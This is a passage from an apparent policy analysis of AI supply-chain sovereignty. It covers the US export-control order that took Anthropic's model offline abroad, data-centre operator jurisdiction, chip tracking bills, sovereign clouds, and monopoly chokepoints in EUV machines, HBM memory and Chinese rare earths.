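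The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, reversing BIS's position since 2009. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

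The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the order did very little to limit what attackers could do.

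On 26 June Commerce exempted selected partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and a group of American organisations regained access to the model. The same week, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost 19 days. Its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for testing them.

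### How allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies. Companies that had built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure didn't help either, because Anthropic could provide the service but wasn't allowed to.

G7 leaders met in France the following week. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the order had arrived just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. A European Commission spokesman said he would challenge Washington to find a more trusted partner than Europe. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". President Macron warned that American AI companies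 could lose value if they switched off access, according to SecurityWeek. He also discussed with leaders and company heads how to give "trusted partners" access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou. In AI, the quickest alternative is an open-weight model. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the ban made these models more attractive because no country can suddenly withdraw them, but that is true only of versions a buyer has already downloaded.

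### What the order did and didn't show about compute

The US government restricted Fable 5 but not the chips that ran it. Those chips could do other work, and a country serving an open-weight model from its own data centre would have been unaffected. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a ChinaTalk podcast episode from that week, includes the complaint that Canadians had lost the models while the chips behind them could still reach China through loopholes.

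The episode also shows that domestic data centres don't protect a country's access to a model that someone else owns. The order applied to foreign users wherever the servers were, and Anthropic had to restore the models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. A government running Fable 5 in a local Amazon data centre would have lost access along with everyone else.

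For a state with its own data centre, the speed and the legal reasoning are more worrying than the loss of one model. Commerce needed only a private letter to make an American company stop serving customers worldwide. If using a model remotely is an export, then using an American company's chips remotely could be one too. Mayer Brown warns that BIS could extend the reasoning to many other cloud services. BIS hasn't clearly done so yet, and when it restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres in November, it attached the licence to the chips. A customer with employees in Canada has also sued to overturn the June order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

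### Two governments with a claim on one data centre

A government usually has legal power over whatever happens on its territory, including in a data centre run by foreigners. International law also allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. An American cloud company operating in Brazil is therefore subject to both Brazilian and American law. The American CLOUD Act, for example, can compel American companies to hand over data stored in other countries. Chinese law makes similar demands of Chinese companies.

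When the two governments disagree, the law doesn't settle who wins in practice. The host can send police to the building, arrest managers or seize the equipment. The operator's home government can fine the parent company and prosecute its executives. If the parent controls the logins from its headquarters, it can shut the service down before the host's police arrive, leaving the host with machines it can't immediately use.

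Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, measured how often this could arise. They searched for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They recorded the nationality of the company that ran each project or provided its cloud services.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
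|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these are the big ones and account for about half of the investment. Domestic companies confirmed as operators account for only a ninth of the investment. Outside China, Chinese companies operate just 1% of the total.

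The largest weakness is that some projects have no known operator. If none of those operators is American, the American share of all investment stays at 48%, and if all of them are, it is 84%. Among projects with a known operator, it is 75%. For AI investment, the range is 56 to 81%. The sample's other flaws could bias the results in either direction. It relies on public announcements, which are scarce for China, and includes planned projects that may never open. Richardson and colleagues use money as a proxy for computing power, although a dollar buys different amounts of it in different countries. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the national programmes of 2025 and 2026.

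The study combines its result with an estimate that 54% of the world's large-scale data centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, American law could reach

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 76%

of global capacity, or 80% using the AI share. Epoch AI's newer figures put 72% of AI compute in the United States and 10% in China. Applying the 56% for AI only to the remaining 18% gives

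0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56 = 82%.

These percentages measure legal claims rather than control. Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim becomes control only if the company cooperates or the government can force it to, and that several governments may have a claim on the same site. But the figures are high enough that a government should check the operator's nationality before calling a data centre sovereign.

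### Could someone switch off the chips?

Every AI project in the study that disclosed its chips used ones designed by American companies, so a working off switch in those chips would matter more than the operator's nationality. Congress is close to requiring location checks, but not an off switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Faisal reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill and expected to publish the text within days. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be an inspection, a declaration by the company or a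 signal from the chip itself. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

To check a chip's location by signal, a server at a known place contacts the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

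10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. A smuggler can make the reply later but not earlier, so the check can confirm that a chip is near its approved site. If the reply is late, the check can't show where the chip has gone. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

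CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by an advocacy group that backs the bill, says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would allow chips to be disabled remotely. The clause it quotes is weaker, saying only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require it. FDD Action (2026), another supporter, says the March version also orders a study of whether to improve the security mechanisms in future.

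Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches, and it would lose foreign customers if anyone found one in its chips. But a buyer can't easily rule one out, because the chips depend on firmware, low-level software that Nvidia writes. A cautious buyer can keep the chips off the internet and test each firmware update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Location checks require chips to be online to respond to a signal, so a buyer who keeps them offline would probably have to accept inspections instead.

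A location check alone can't switch off a chip, but it could lead to other penalties. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would let Commerce demand a report whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm what it should. Commerce could then refuse licences for spare parts and new chips. The bill text that Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export or transfer, so machines already installed seem not to be covered unless they are transferred.

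A separate House proposal from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would, however, let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or stop dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill covers models rather than facilities, but stopping an American model would still cut off its foreign customers.

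### What sovereign clouds change

American cloud companies say that customers can avoid this exposure by buying their "sovereign" clouds, which limit what the parent company, and so its government, can see or do. Meinhardt and colleagues find large differences between these products.

In the simplest version, the American company still runs everything. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw them at any time, which makes their data unreadable to Microsoft. This protects well against spying but does not prevent a shutdown. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. That could help if a judge acts quickly, but in June Anthropic had to comply with an order the same evening.

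Other versions put a local company in charge. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, runs one built on Microsoft's. French companies manage access to the systems, so the US government has no American operator to order to shut them down. It could still forbid Google or Microsoft from supplying updates. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is physically separate from its other data centres, and only EU residents run it, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. If the US government ordered Amazon to shut it down, the effect would depend on whether the staff in Europe obeyed.

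The companies also sell clouds that are disconnected from their global networks, mostly to defence and intelligence agencies. Nobody can send a shutdown command to a truly disconnected system, but the customer has to bring in every update by hand. Meinhardt and colleagues question how isolated some of these clouds are.

The suppliers' reply is therefore convincing for clouds that local companies run or that work while disconnected, and weak for the standard product with extra controls. Sovereign versions cost more and are more complicated to run. But a hyperscaler has a place in the queue for chips that a small state lacks, so a state might reasonably accept a locally run version of the hyperscaler's cloud if it couldn't otherwise get the machines.

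### One data centre, three operators

In the example country, which has 10 million regular AI users and an annual output of $500 billion, a local company owns the data centre. The centre has 25,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and cost $1.3 billion. An American cloud company operates the centre, which serves Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model the country's government downloaded from China's Moonshot AI. During a trade dispute, Washington orders the operator to stop.

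Service ends the day the operator withdraws the logins and the software that assigns work to the machines, even though the building still has power and the chips are undamaged. The government can take over the building under its own law, but it then has to reset thousands of servers, install open-source software and load its own copy of the model, if it kept one. A team that had rehearsed might restore basic service within days, while one starting from nothing could need weeks or months.

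If AI does 5% of the country's work, the upper limit of $2.1 billion for a month's loss is about $68 million a day. At that rate, three weeks would cost $1.4 billion, more than the data centre did. Employing a hundred local engineers would cost $15 million a year, less than a quarter of one day's loss at that limit.

The table compares this arrangement with a French-style cloud, in which a local company runs American software, and with a national operator that uses open-source software. In each case, the US government also blocks spare parts, updates and new chips.

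| Time since the order | American operator | Local company, American software | National operator, open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | Nothing works | Everything works | Everything works |
| A month | Basic services, if a local team has taken over | Everything, without updates | Everything |
| A year | 90 to 95% of the chips, on new software | 90 to 95% of the chips, on ageing software that needs replacing | 90 to 95% of the chips |

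Changing the operator removes the risk of a sudden shutdown, but the country's position would still decline gradually without new chips. After a year, it would have almost all its old capacity but a much smaller share of the world's, and its Nvidia firmware would be a year out of date. A Chinese operator would keep the service running if the US ordered it shut down, but Beijing could also order a shutdown.

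Washington has the least power over the downloaded model. Moonshot could keep supplying new versions throughout the dispute. If Beijing stopped Moonshot from publishing, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still run, but it would go from three months behind the best public models in December 2026 to about fifteen months behind a year later. If the country had used a closed American model instead of Kimi, changing the operator would have gained it very little, because an order to the developer would stop the service within hours, whoever ran the building.

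## Testing whether an input can be monopolised

A state can replace a foreign operator within weeks or months, but it can't learn to make memory chips or lithography machines in that time. Anyone who controls such an input might be able to stop a rival's AI programme without touching its data centres. Whether a supplier can do this depends not only on its market share but also on how long the buyer can manage on its stocks and what the supplier needs from other countries.

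A monopoly is a market with a single seller, who normally wants to sell, though at a higher price than competition would allow. Foreclosure means denying rivals an input, by refusing to sell it to them or by buying up the supply. A supplier loses sales by refusing customers, so it needs a reason, such as a competitor it wants to hold back, a customer who pays it to refuse the others, or an order from its government. Foreclosure works only at a chokepoint, where suppliers are few. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but it sells them to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan. It refuses Chinese chipmakers because it can't get an export licence.

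### Six questions

1. **How many suppliers are there?** Only those that could fill a large order count.
2. **How long would a new supplier need?** A high price attracts competitors, but some need a decade.
3. **What could the buyer use instead?** A worse substitute may be good enough in an emergency.
4. **Can the buyer store it?** Stocks give the buyer time to find another source.
5. **Which state can give the supplier orders?** Competing firms in one country can all receive the same order.
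6. **What does the supplier need in return?** A supplier that depends on its customers, or on their governments, risks retaliation.

A shortage lasts as long as new supply takes to arrive, minus the time the buyer can manage on stocks and substitutes. If a new refinery takes 24 months and the buyer has six months of stock, the shortage lasts 18 months.

A large market share doesn't always let a country monopolise an input. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists many lesser-known concentrations in chipmaking, using data from about 2021. Japanese firms had 88% of the market for machines that move wafers around a factory, but the technology is fairly simple and at least five other countries make them. American firms sold 96% of chip design software, but many countries design chips, and software is easier to transfer than a machine. Japan's 96% share of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive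 chemicals looks more dangerous, because advanced lithography can't work without them.

Market shares can also change quickly. SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue fell from 58% to 50% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung had 33% and Micron 18% (EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*). The bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion (권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). A buyer can therefore make the three firms compete for its orders when they have spare capacity. But two of them are Korean, so an order from the South Korean government could affect more than four-fifths of the market.

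Refined minerals are even more concentrated. China does about 60% of the world's rare-earth mining but more than 90% of the refining, according to *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*. For the heavier rare earths, the consultancy CRU puts China's share of separation capacity at about 99%.

The table applies the six questions to the main inputs. The entry times are rough judgements based on the projects and expert estimates available in late 2026.

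| Input | Main suppliers | Time for a new supplier | Substitutes | Storage | States in command | What suppliers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Until 2030 at the earliest, perhaps much longer | Repeated DUV exposures | Installed machines last for years with parts and service | Netherlands and United States | American and German components |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, nearly all AI chips; Samsung and Intel also have EUV | At least 5 years, with foreign help | Older processes, which need more chips and power | Finished chips keep | Taiwan and United States | ASML's machines, imported fuel |
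| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Several years | Slower memory, or memory on the processor | Yes | South Korea and United States | Chipmaking machines, long-term orders |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of it; some independent firms | 1 to 3 years for an experienced firm | Designs that avoid it, such as Cerebras's | Finished chips keep | Taiwan and United States | Equipment, memory |
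| Gallium and rare earths | China, most gallium and over 90% of rare-earth refining | 2027 or 2028 for the first plants, about 2035 for most | Few in demanding uses | Yes, cheaply | China | Export markets, foreign technology |
| Helium | A few countries, mainly the United States and Qatar | Several years | Recycling | Weeks as a liquid, longer underground | United States and Qatar | Gas production, safe shipping |
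| Large turbines and transformers | Three main turbine makers; more for transformers | About 2 years for an existing maker to expand | Small engines, solar with batteries | Yes | United States, Germany, Japan | Skilled workers, steady orders |
| Electricity | Many power stations, usually one grid | 1 to 4 years for a separate supply | On-site generators | Hours in batteries, days as diesel | The host state | Fuel, paying customers |

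EUV machines and refined rare earths are the strongest chokepoints in the table. Each has one dominant source and poor substitutes, and new suppliers are slow to enter the market. A buyer can weaken the rare-earth chokepoint fairly easily by stockpiling, though, because a factory needs only small amounts and the materials store well. EUV machines are harder to stockpile because each one needs regular service.

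Supply can also fail without a monopolist. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, and Qatar ships its helium through the Strait of Hormuz. A war there can cut off customers the seller is willing to supply.

### Which supplier captures the gain

When a facility needs every one of its inputs, the supplier of the scarcest can take most of the profit, even if its product is a small part of the cost. Electricity shows how large the difference between cost and value can be. Suppose that a 100-megawatt site pays $80 per megawatt-hour and runs for all 730 hours of a month. Its bill is

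100 × 730 × $80 = $5.8 million.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate such a site's revenue at nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At the lower rent OpenAI paid in 2025, revenue would be about $140 million a month, still 24 times the bill.

Without electricity, the revenue is zero. If the owner had no other source of electricity, and no other costs it could avoid by closing, it would pay up to $200 million rather than shut down for the month. That is about $2,700 per megawatt-hour, or 34 times the assumed price. Power companies can't usually charge anything like this, because regulators limit their prices and customers can bring in generators. The supplier's pricing power therefore depends on the cost of the buyer's next-best option.

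In 2026 memory makers were in a much better position. SK Hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue of about $75 billion as operating profit (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*). Bernstein estimates that only about a tenth of that revenue came from HBM. Most of the rest came from ordinary memory, which cloud companies also buy for their servers. Manufacturers had moved capacity to their most advanced products, leaving older kinds of memory in short supply too, so people buying phones and PCs bore part of the cost of the AI boom.

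Large buyers use long-term contracts to cap the price they pay, but a state that places a single order has no such cap. About half of all purchases of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were under these contracts, according to the research firm TrendForce (박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

### Why several monopolists can be worse than one

An AI chip passes through several near-monopolies before it reaches a data centre. A single owner of all of them could charge less in total than separate owners do. In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot showed that this can happen when buyers need the products together, using the example of copper and zinc, the ingredients of brass.

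Suppose that buyers want 100 − P units of a finished product when its price is P, and that the inputs cost nothing to make. A single owner of every input earns P × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of 50. Now suppose that two firms each own one input and set their prices separately. If the first charges p and the second charges q, the first earns

p × (100 − p − q).

The first firm's best price is (100 − q) ÷ 2, where q is the second firm's price. The second firm's best price follows the same rule, so both charge 33.3 and buyers pay 66.7 in total. With three firms, each charges 25 and buyers pay 75.

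| Separate owners | Price of each input | Total price | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |

The separate owners sell less and earn less in total than a single owner would, because each ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its price. A merger would help both the owners and their customers.

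Real suppliers can avoid some of this loss by agreeing on prices and quantities in advance, as chip designers do with TSMC. The result also doesn't cover access. A single owner that only wants profit charges 50 and serves anyone who pays. If it also develops AI, or takes orders from a government, it may want to exclude some customers, and it no longer needs anyone else's agreement to do so. A buyer facing several monopolists pays more, but those monopolists are less likely to all want to exclude the same customers.

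### How quickly a cut-off works

A facility that loses electricity stops almost at once, but one that can't get new chips keeps running and only falls behind. Epoch AI finds that chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year. If world capacity grows at the same rate, a country that adds nothing will have 40% of its former share after a year (1 ÷ 2.5).

| Time since the cut-off | No electricity | No new chips | No new chips, and 10% of the old ones fail each year |
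|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 years | 0% | 16% | 13% |
| 3 years | 0% | 6% | 5% |

The percentages compare the country's share of world computing with its share at the start. Its absolute output might still rise, because better software gets more out of the same chips. A chip embargo therefore does little to stop a hospital using AI next month, but within two years it can ruin a country's chances of competing at the frontier.

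Cutting off an input further back in the chain takes even longer to have an effect. If ASML stopped selling machines to a chipmaker, the chipmaker could keep producing with the ones it had, as SMIC does. The cutoff would affect its customers' data centres only once the chipmaker had fallen behind rivals with newer factories. Refusing to service the installed machines would work faster.

The host state usually controls the input whose loss would stop a facility at once, while losing the inputs that foreigners control mostly takes months or years to have its full effect. This limits what a foreign monopolist can do in a short dispute, except against a country that imports its electricity or gas.

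Computing power is itself an input to other industries, so a country with many data centres could try to withhold it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such a country to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They argue that even a single-digit share of world supply could do real damage if its owner could credibly take it offline. Growth weakens the comparison. At 2.5-fold a year, the rest of the world would make up for the loss of 5% in

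ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.056 years,

or about three weeks. Customers who relied on those particular data centres would suffer more, but oil importers have never been able to count on growth like that.

### Could the first developer lock everyone else out?

A private company might try to do what a state can do with an embargo. The argument that the first developer of very powerful AI could lock out its rivals has five premises:

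1. One developer gets well ahead of everyone else.
2. Its lead brings in enough money to outbid the others for a scarce input.
3. Suppliers agree to serve it alone, or it buys them or builds its own plants.
4. Rivals can't find another source before the lead becomes permanent.
5. No government with power over the suppliers intervenes.

The developer would need to control only one input, as long as nobody could build AI chips without it. HBM is an obvious candidate. Bernstein estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix sold $16.3 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026. If Micron kept its 18% share from the second quarter, the world total was about $20 billion, or $80 billion a year. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, so it couldn't have bought the whole supply. But America's biggest technology companies were spending about $670 billion that year on computing infrastructure,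 according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter. A developer with a large lead might be able to afford the whole supply within a few years.

Whether it would be worth paying is another matter. Take the same demand as before, now for AI services, and suppose that two equal developers compete. Each chooses how much to sell given what the other sells, and each ends up selling 33.3 units at a price of 33.3, for a profit of 1,111. Either of them alone would earn 2,500. Shutting out the rival is therefore worth

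2,500 − 1,111 = 1,389

to the leader, while the rival would pay at most 1,111 to stay in business. If a single company supplied the input, the leader could outbid its rival and have money left over.

If there are two suppliers, the leader has to pay both to refuse the rival. Each could charge the rival up to 1,111 if the other refused, so paying both costs 2,222, which is more than the leader gains. If a supplier could get only half of the rival's profit, the leader could afford to pay two suppliers (1,111) but not three (1,667). On this arithmetic, the three HBM makers are a real obstacle to a lockout. The model leaves out any political or military value of being alone at the frontier, which could make a developer or its backers willing to pay much more.

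The reported memory deals fit the second premise better than the third. Customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, and in October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month, about 40% of world output according to press reports. The letters were not orders, however, and a year later SK Hynix had long-term agreements with 14 major customers. A supplier has good reason to keep several customers, because a sole customer could demand lower prices.

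Customers have paid to develop a chokepoint before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and to fund its research on EUV and other technology. ASML still sold the resulting machines to other chipmakers. ASML would be the most tempting target for a lockout, since it has no competitor and ships only a few dozen EUV machines a year. Forty of the newest model, at $350 million each, would cost $14 billion. But rivals would still have the chips from machines already installed, and the Dutch and American governments could block the sales.

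A developer could instead try to make its own chips. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, told shareholders of his car company Tesla in November 2025 that Tesla would probably have to build a gigantic chip factory. Such a plant would still need ASML's machines and a source of memory chips. It would lock other developers out only if it took supplies they needed, and once running it would free some of TSMC's capacity for them. Even with IBM's process and unrestricted access to equipment, Rapidus planned to take five years from its founding to reach volume production.

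The strongest reason to take the argument seriously is that AI may speed up AI research. On Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a rival that matched the leader's researchers but got no new chips would work at 66% of the leader's pace after one year and 29% after three. This assumes that they start level and that the leader's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. If AI did the researchers' work, labour would depend on chips too, and the rival's relative pace would fall in proportion to its relative computing power, to 40% after one year and 6% after three. A lockout of only two or three years might then be enough.

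AI can help rivals as well, since the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public ones in December 2026. Even an AI that is an excellent researcher can't get a chip factory built as fast as it can design one. Builders have to pour concrete, suppliers grind mirrors, and engineers run thousands of wafers to find out why some fail. These delays protect the leader from new competitors, but they also stop it from quickly replacing the suppliers it depends on.

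The fifth premise is the weakest. The governments of South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States all have power over companies the developer would need, and their own firms would be among those locked out. The US government took Anthropic's best public model off the market within hours in June 2026, which suggests a developer can't ignore its own government. A lockout is more plausible if the developer's government wants it. The US government already decides which countries need a licence for American-designed chips, and it could favour one company in the same way.

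### How states use the hubs that companies build

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why states can so often get such power. They treat the world economy as a network of nodes, such as banks or factories, joined by ties. New participants tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because these offer more partners, lower costs and more experience, so a few nodes become hubs. Companies create these hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can give the hubs orders.

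A state can use a hub to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal or physical power over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that power.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 by 2016, by which time a bank without access could hardly trade abroad. The United States could use SWIFT to gather information and to exclude other countries, but only if its European allies agreed. With the internet, it could make American companies hand over information without its allies' agreement, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting off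 other countries.

AI supply chains give Washington both kinds of power. G42's system in the UAE, which shows its American partners how the chips are used, is an example of the first, and the order to Anthropic is an example of the second. Washington is in much the same position with EUV machines as with SWIFT, because it needs Dutch cooperation to get the full effect.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence Farrell and Newman criticise, expected such imbalances to shrink. They argued that a network can have several hubs, that dependence is usually mutual, and that others fill the gaps over time. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. TSMC's position supports this, since it has kept its lead despite large subsidies to its competitors. But China now has its own hub in minerals, as Keohane and Nye might have expected.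 This hasn't made dependence on chips any more equal, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

Farrell and Newman don't expect their theory to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Rare-earth ore comes fairly close to that description, since several countries mine it, but most of it has to go through a hub, China's refineries, before a factory can use it.

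### China's minerals as a test

China began restricting exports of gallium in 2023 and added more materials over the next two years, usually after a new American tariff or technology control. On 4 April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon* (Teer 2026), a study for the EU's security research institute, describes how supplies then fell almost everywhere, although China's dispute was with the United States. Teer suggests that China applied the controls to other countries too because companies there could otherwise have bought the materials and sent them on to the United States.

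In October 2025 Beijing announced much broader rules, modelled on the American foreign direct product rule. Sending a component from Germany to Ukraine, for example, might have required a Chinese licence if it contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. Beijing suspended these rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. The White House announced that China had in effect agreed to remove all the controls it had imposed since 2023. China never publicly said so, as Teer (2026) points out in *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, and its exports of key materials stayed below normal.

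| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences since 2023 | Gallium, germanium and, later, other materials | In force |
| Ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on military use | Dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
| Licences of April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including yttrium and dysprosium, and magnets | In force |
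| Rules of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China announced both extensions in November 2026, each for only two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; 王, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The military ban was never part of the truce (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026), and exporters still needed the April 2025 licences in December (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

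Yttrium shows how the controls can affect AI. Toolmakers coat parts of their etching machines with it, because the plasma that carves the wafer also erodes the machine, and loose particles ruin chips. Turbine makers use it in coatings that protect blades from heat. A shortage can therefore affect the supply of both chips and power.

Japan has had the worst of it. In early 2026 China stopped exports of certain materials to Japan, after Prime Minister Takaichi had said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Gallium shipments resumed after four months, according to Nurmamat (2026), in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*. But China sold Japan only 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 887 a year earlier (王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). Even with purchases from elsewhere, Japan's total imports fell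 by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. It would therefore normally have imported about 980 tonnes, which at the Chinese price of $9,144 a tonne would cost

980 × $9,144 = $9 million.

Japanese officials and traders warned in October that this shortage could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, as EconoTimes reported in *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning*. Japan's economy minister denied that supplies were so low.

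The damage so far has been smaller than one would expect from the price. Two North American coating companies paused some production in February 2026, and Reuters reported in May that one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue each month because it couldn't get Chinese licences. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said in the autumn that its production was unaffected. Big manufacturers hold stocks, and so do the traders and parts makers who supply them. Outsiders don't know how much is left, so they can't tell whether Japan has months of supply or is about to run out.

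China also gained a good deal from the restrictions. Teer credits them with lower American tariffs, a halt to new technology controls and the reversal of some existing ones. Companies that apply for a licence have to describe their products, factories and customers, so Beijing gains information about them (the panopticon effect) as well as the power to cut off their supply (the chokepoint effect). Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the precedent set by the restrictions matters more than the tariffs that provoked them (Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*).

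Beijing has avoided cutting off supplies completely for most countries. Teer argues that a complete cut-off would have set off an all-out effort to replace China, while a partial one keeps customers short and dependent. Some replacement has started anyway. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. The Australian producer Lynas plans to make it in Malaysia by 2028, and ore from Brazil should start reaching a French refinery the same year.

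High prices have been slow to attract more refineries. Yttrium oxide sold for about $1,650 a kilogram in North America in November 2026, about 185 times the Chinese price, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). But a bank deciding whether to finance a refinery needs to know what its product will sell for once the plant is running. If Beijing relaxed its controls just as the refinery opened in 2028, the refinery might have to compete with yttrium at $9 a kilogram.

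## Keeping inputs open: what restrains a monopolist and what states can add

High prices attract competitors, so a seller who wants to keep a monopoly for decades has a reason to set its price too low for a rival's plant to pay for itself. This protects customers from the highest prices, but it does much less to stop a government from ordering the seller to cut them off, because the government isn't trying to make money.

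Yttrium prices show why competitors hesitate even after a cut-off. Suppose that a refinery costs $100 million to build, makes 500 tonnes of yttrium oxide a year and spends $60 on each kilogram. At the North American price of November 2026 it would earn

500,000 × ($1,650 − $60) = $795 million

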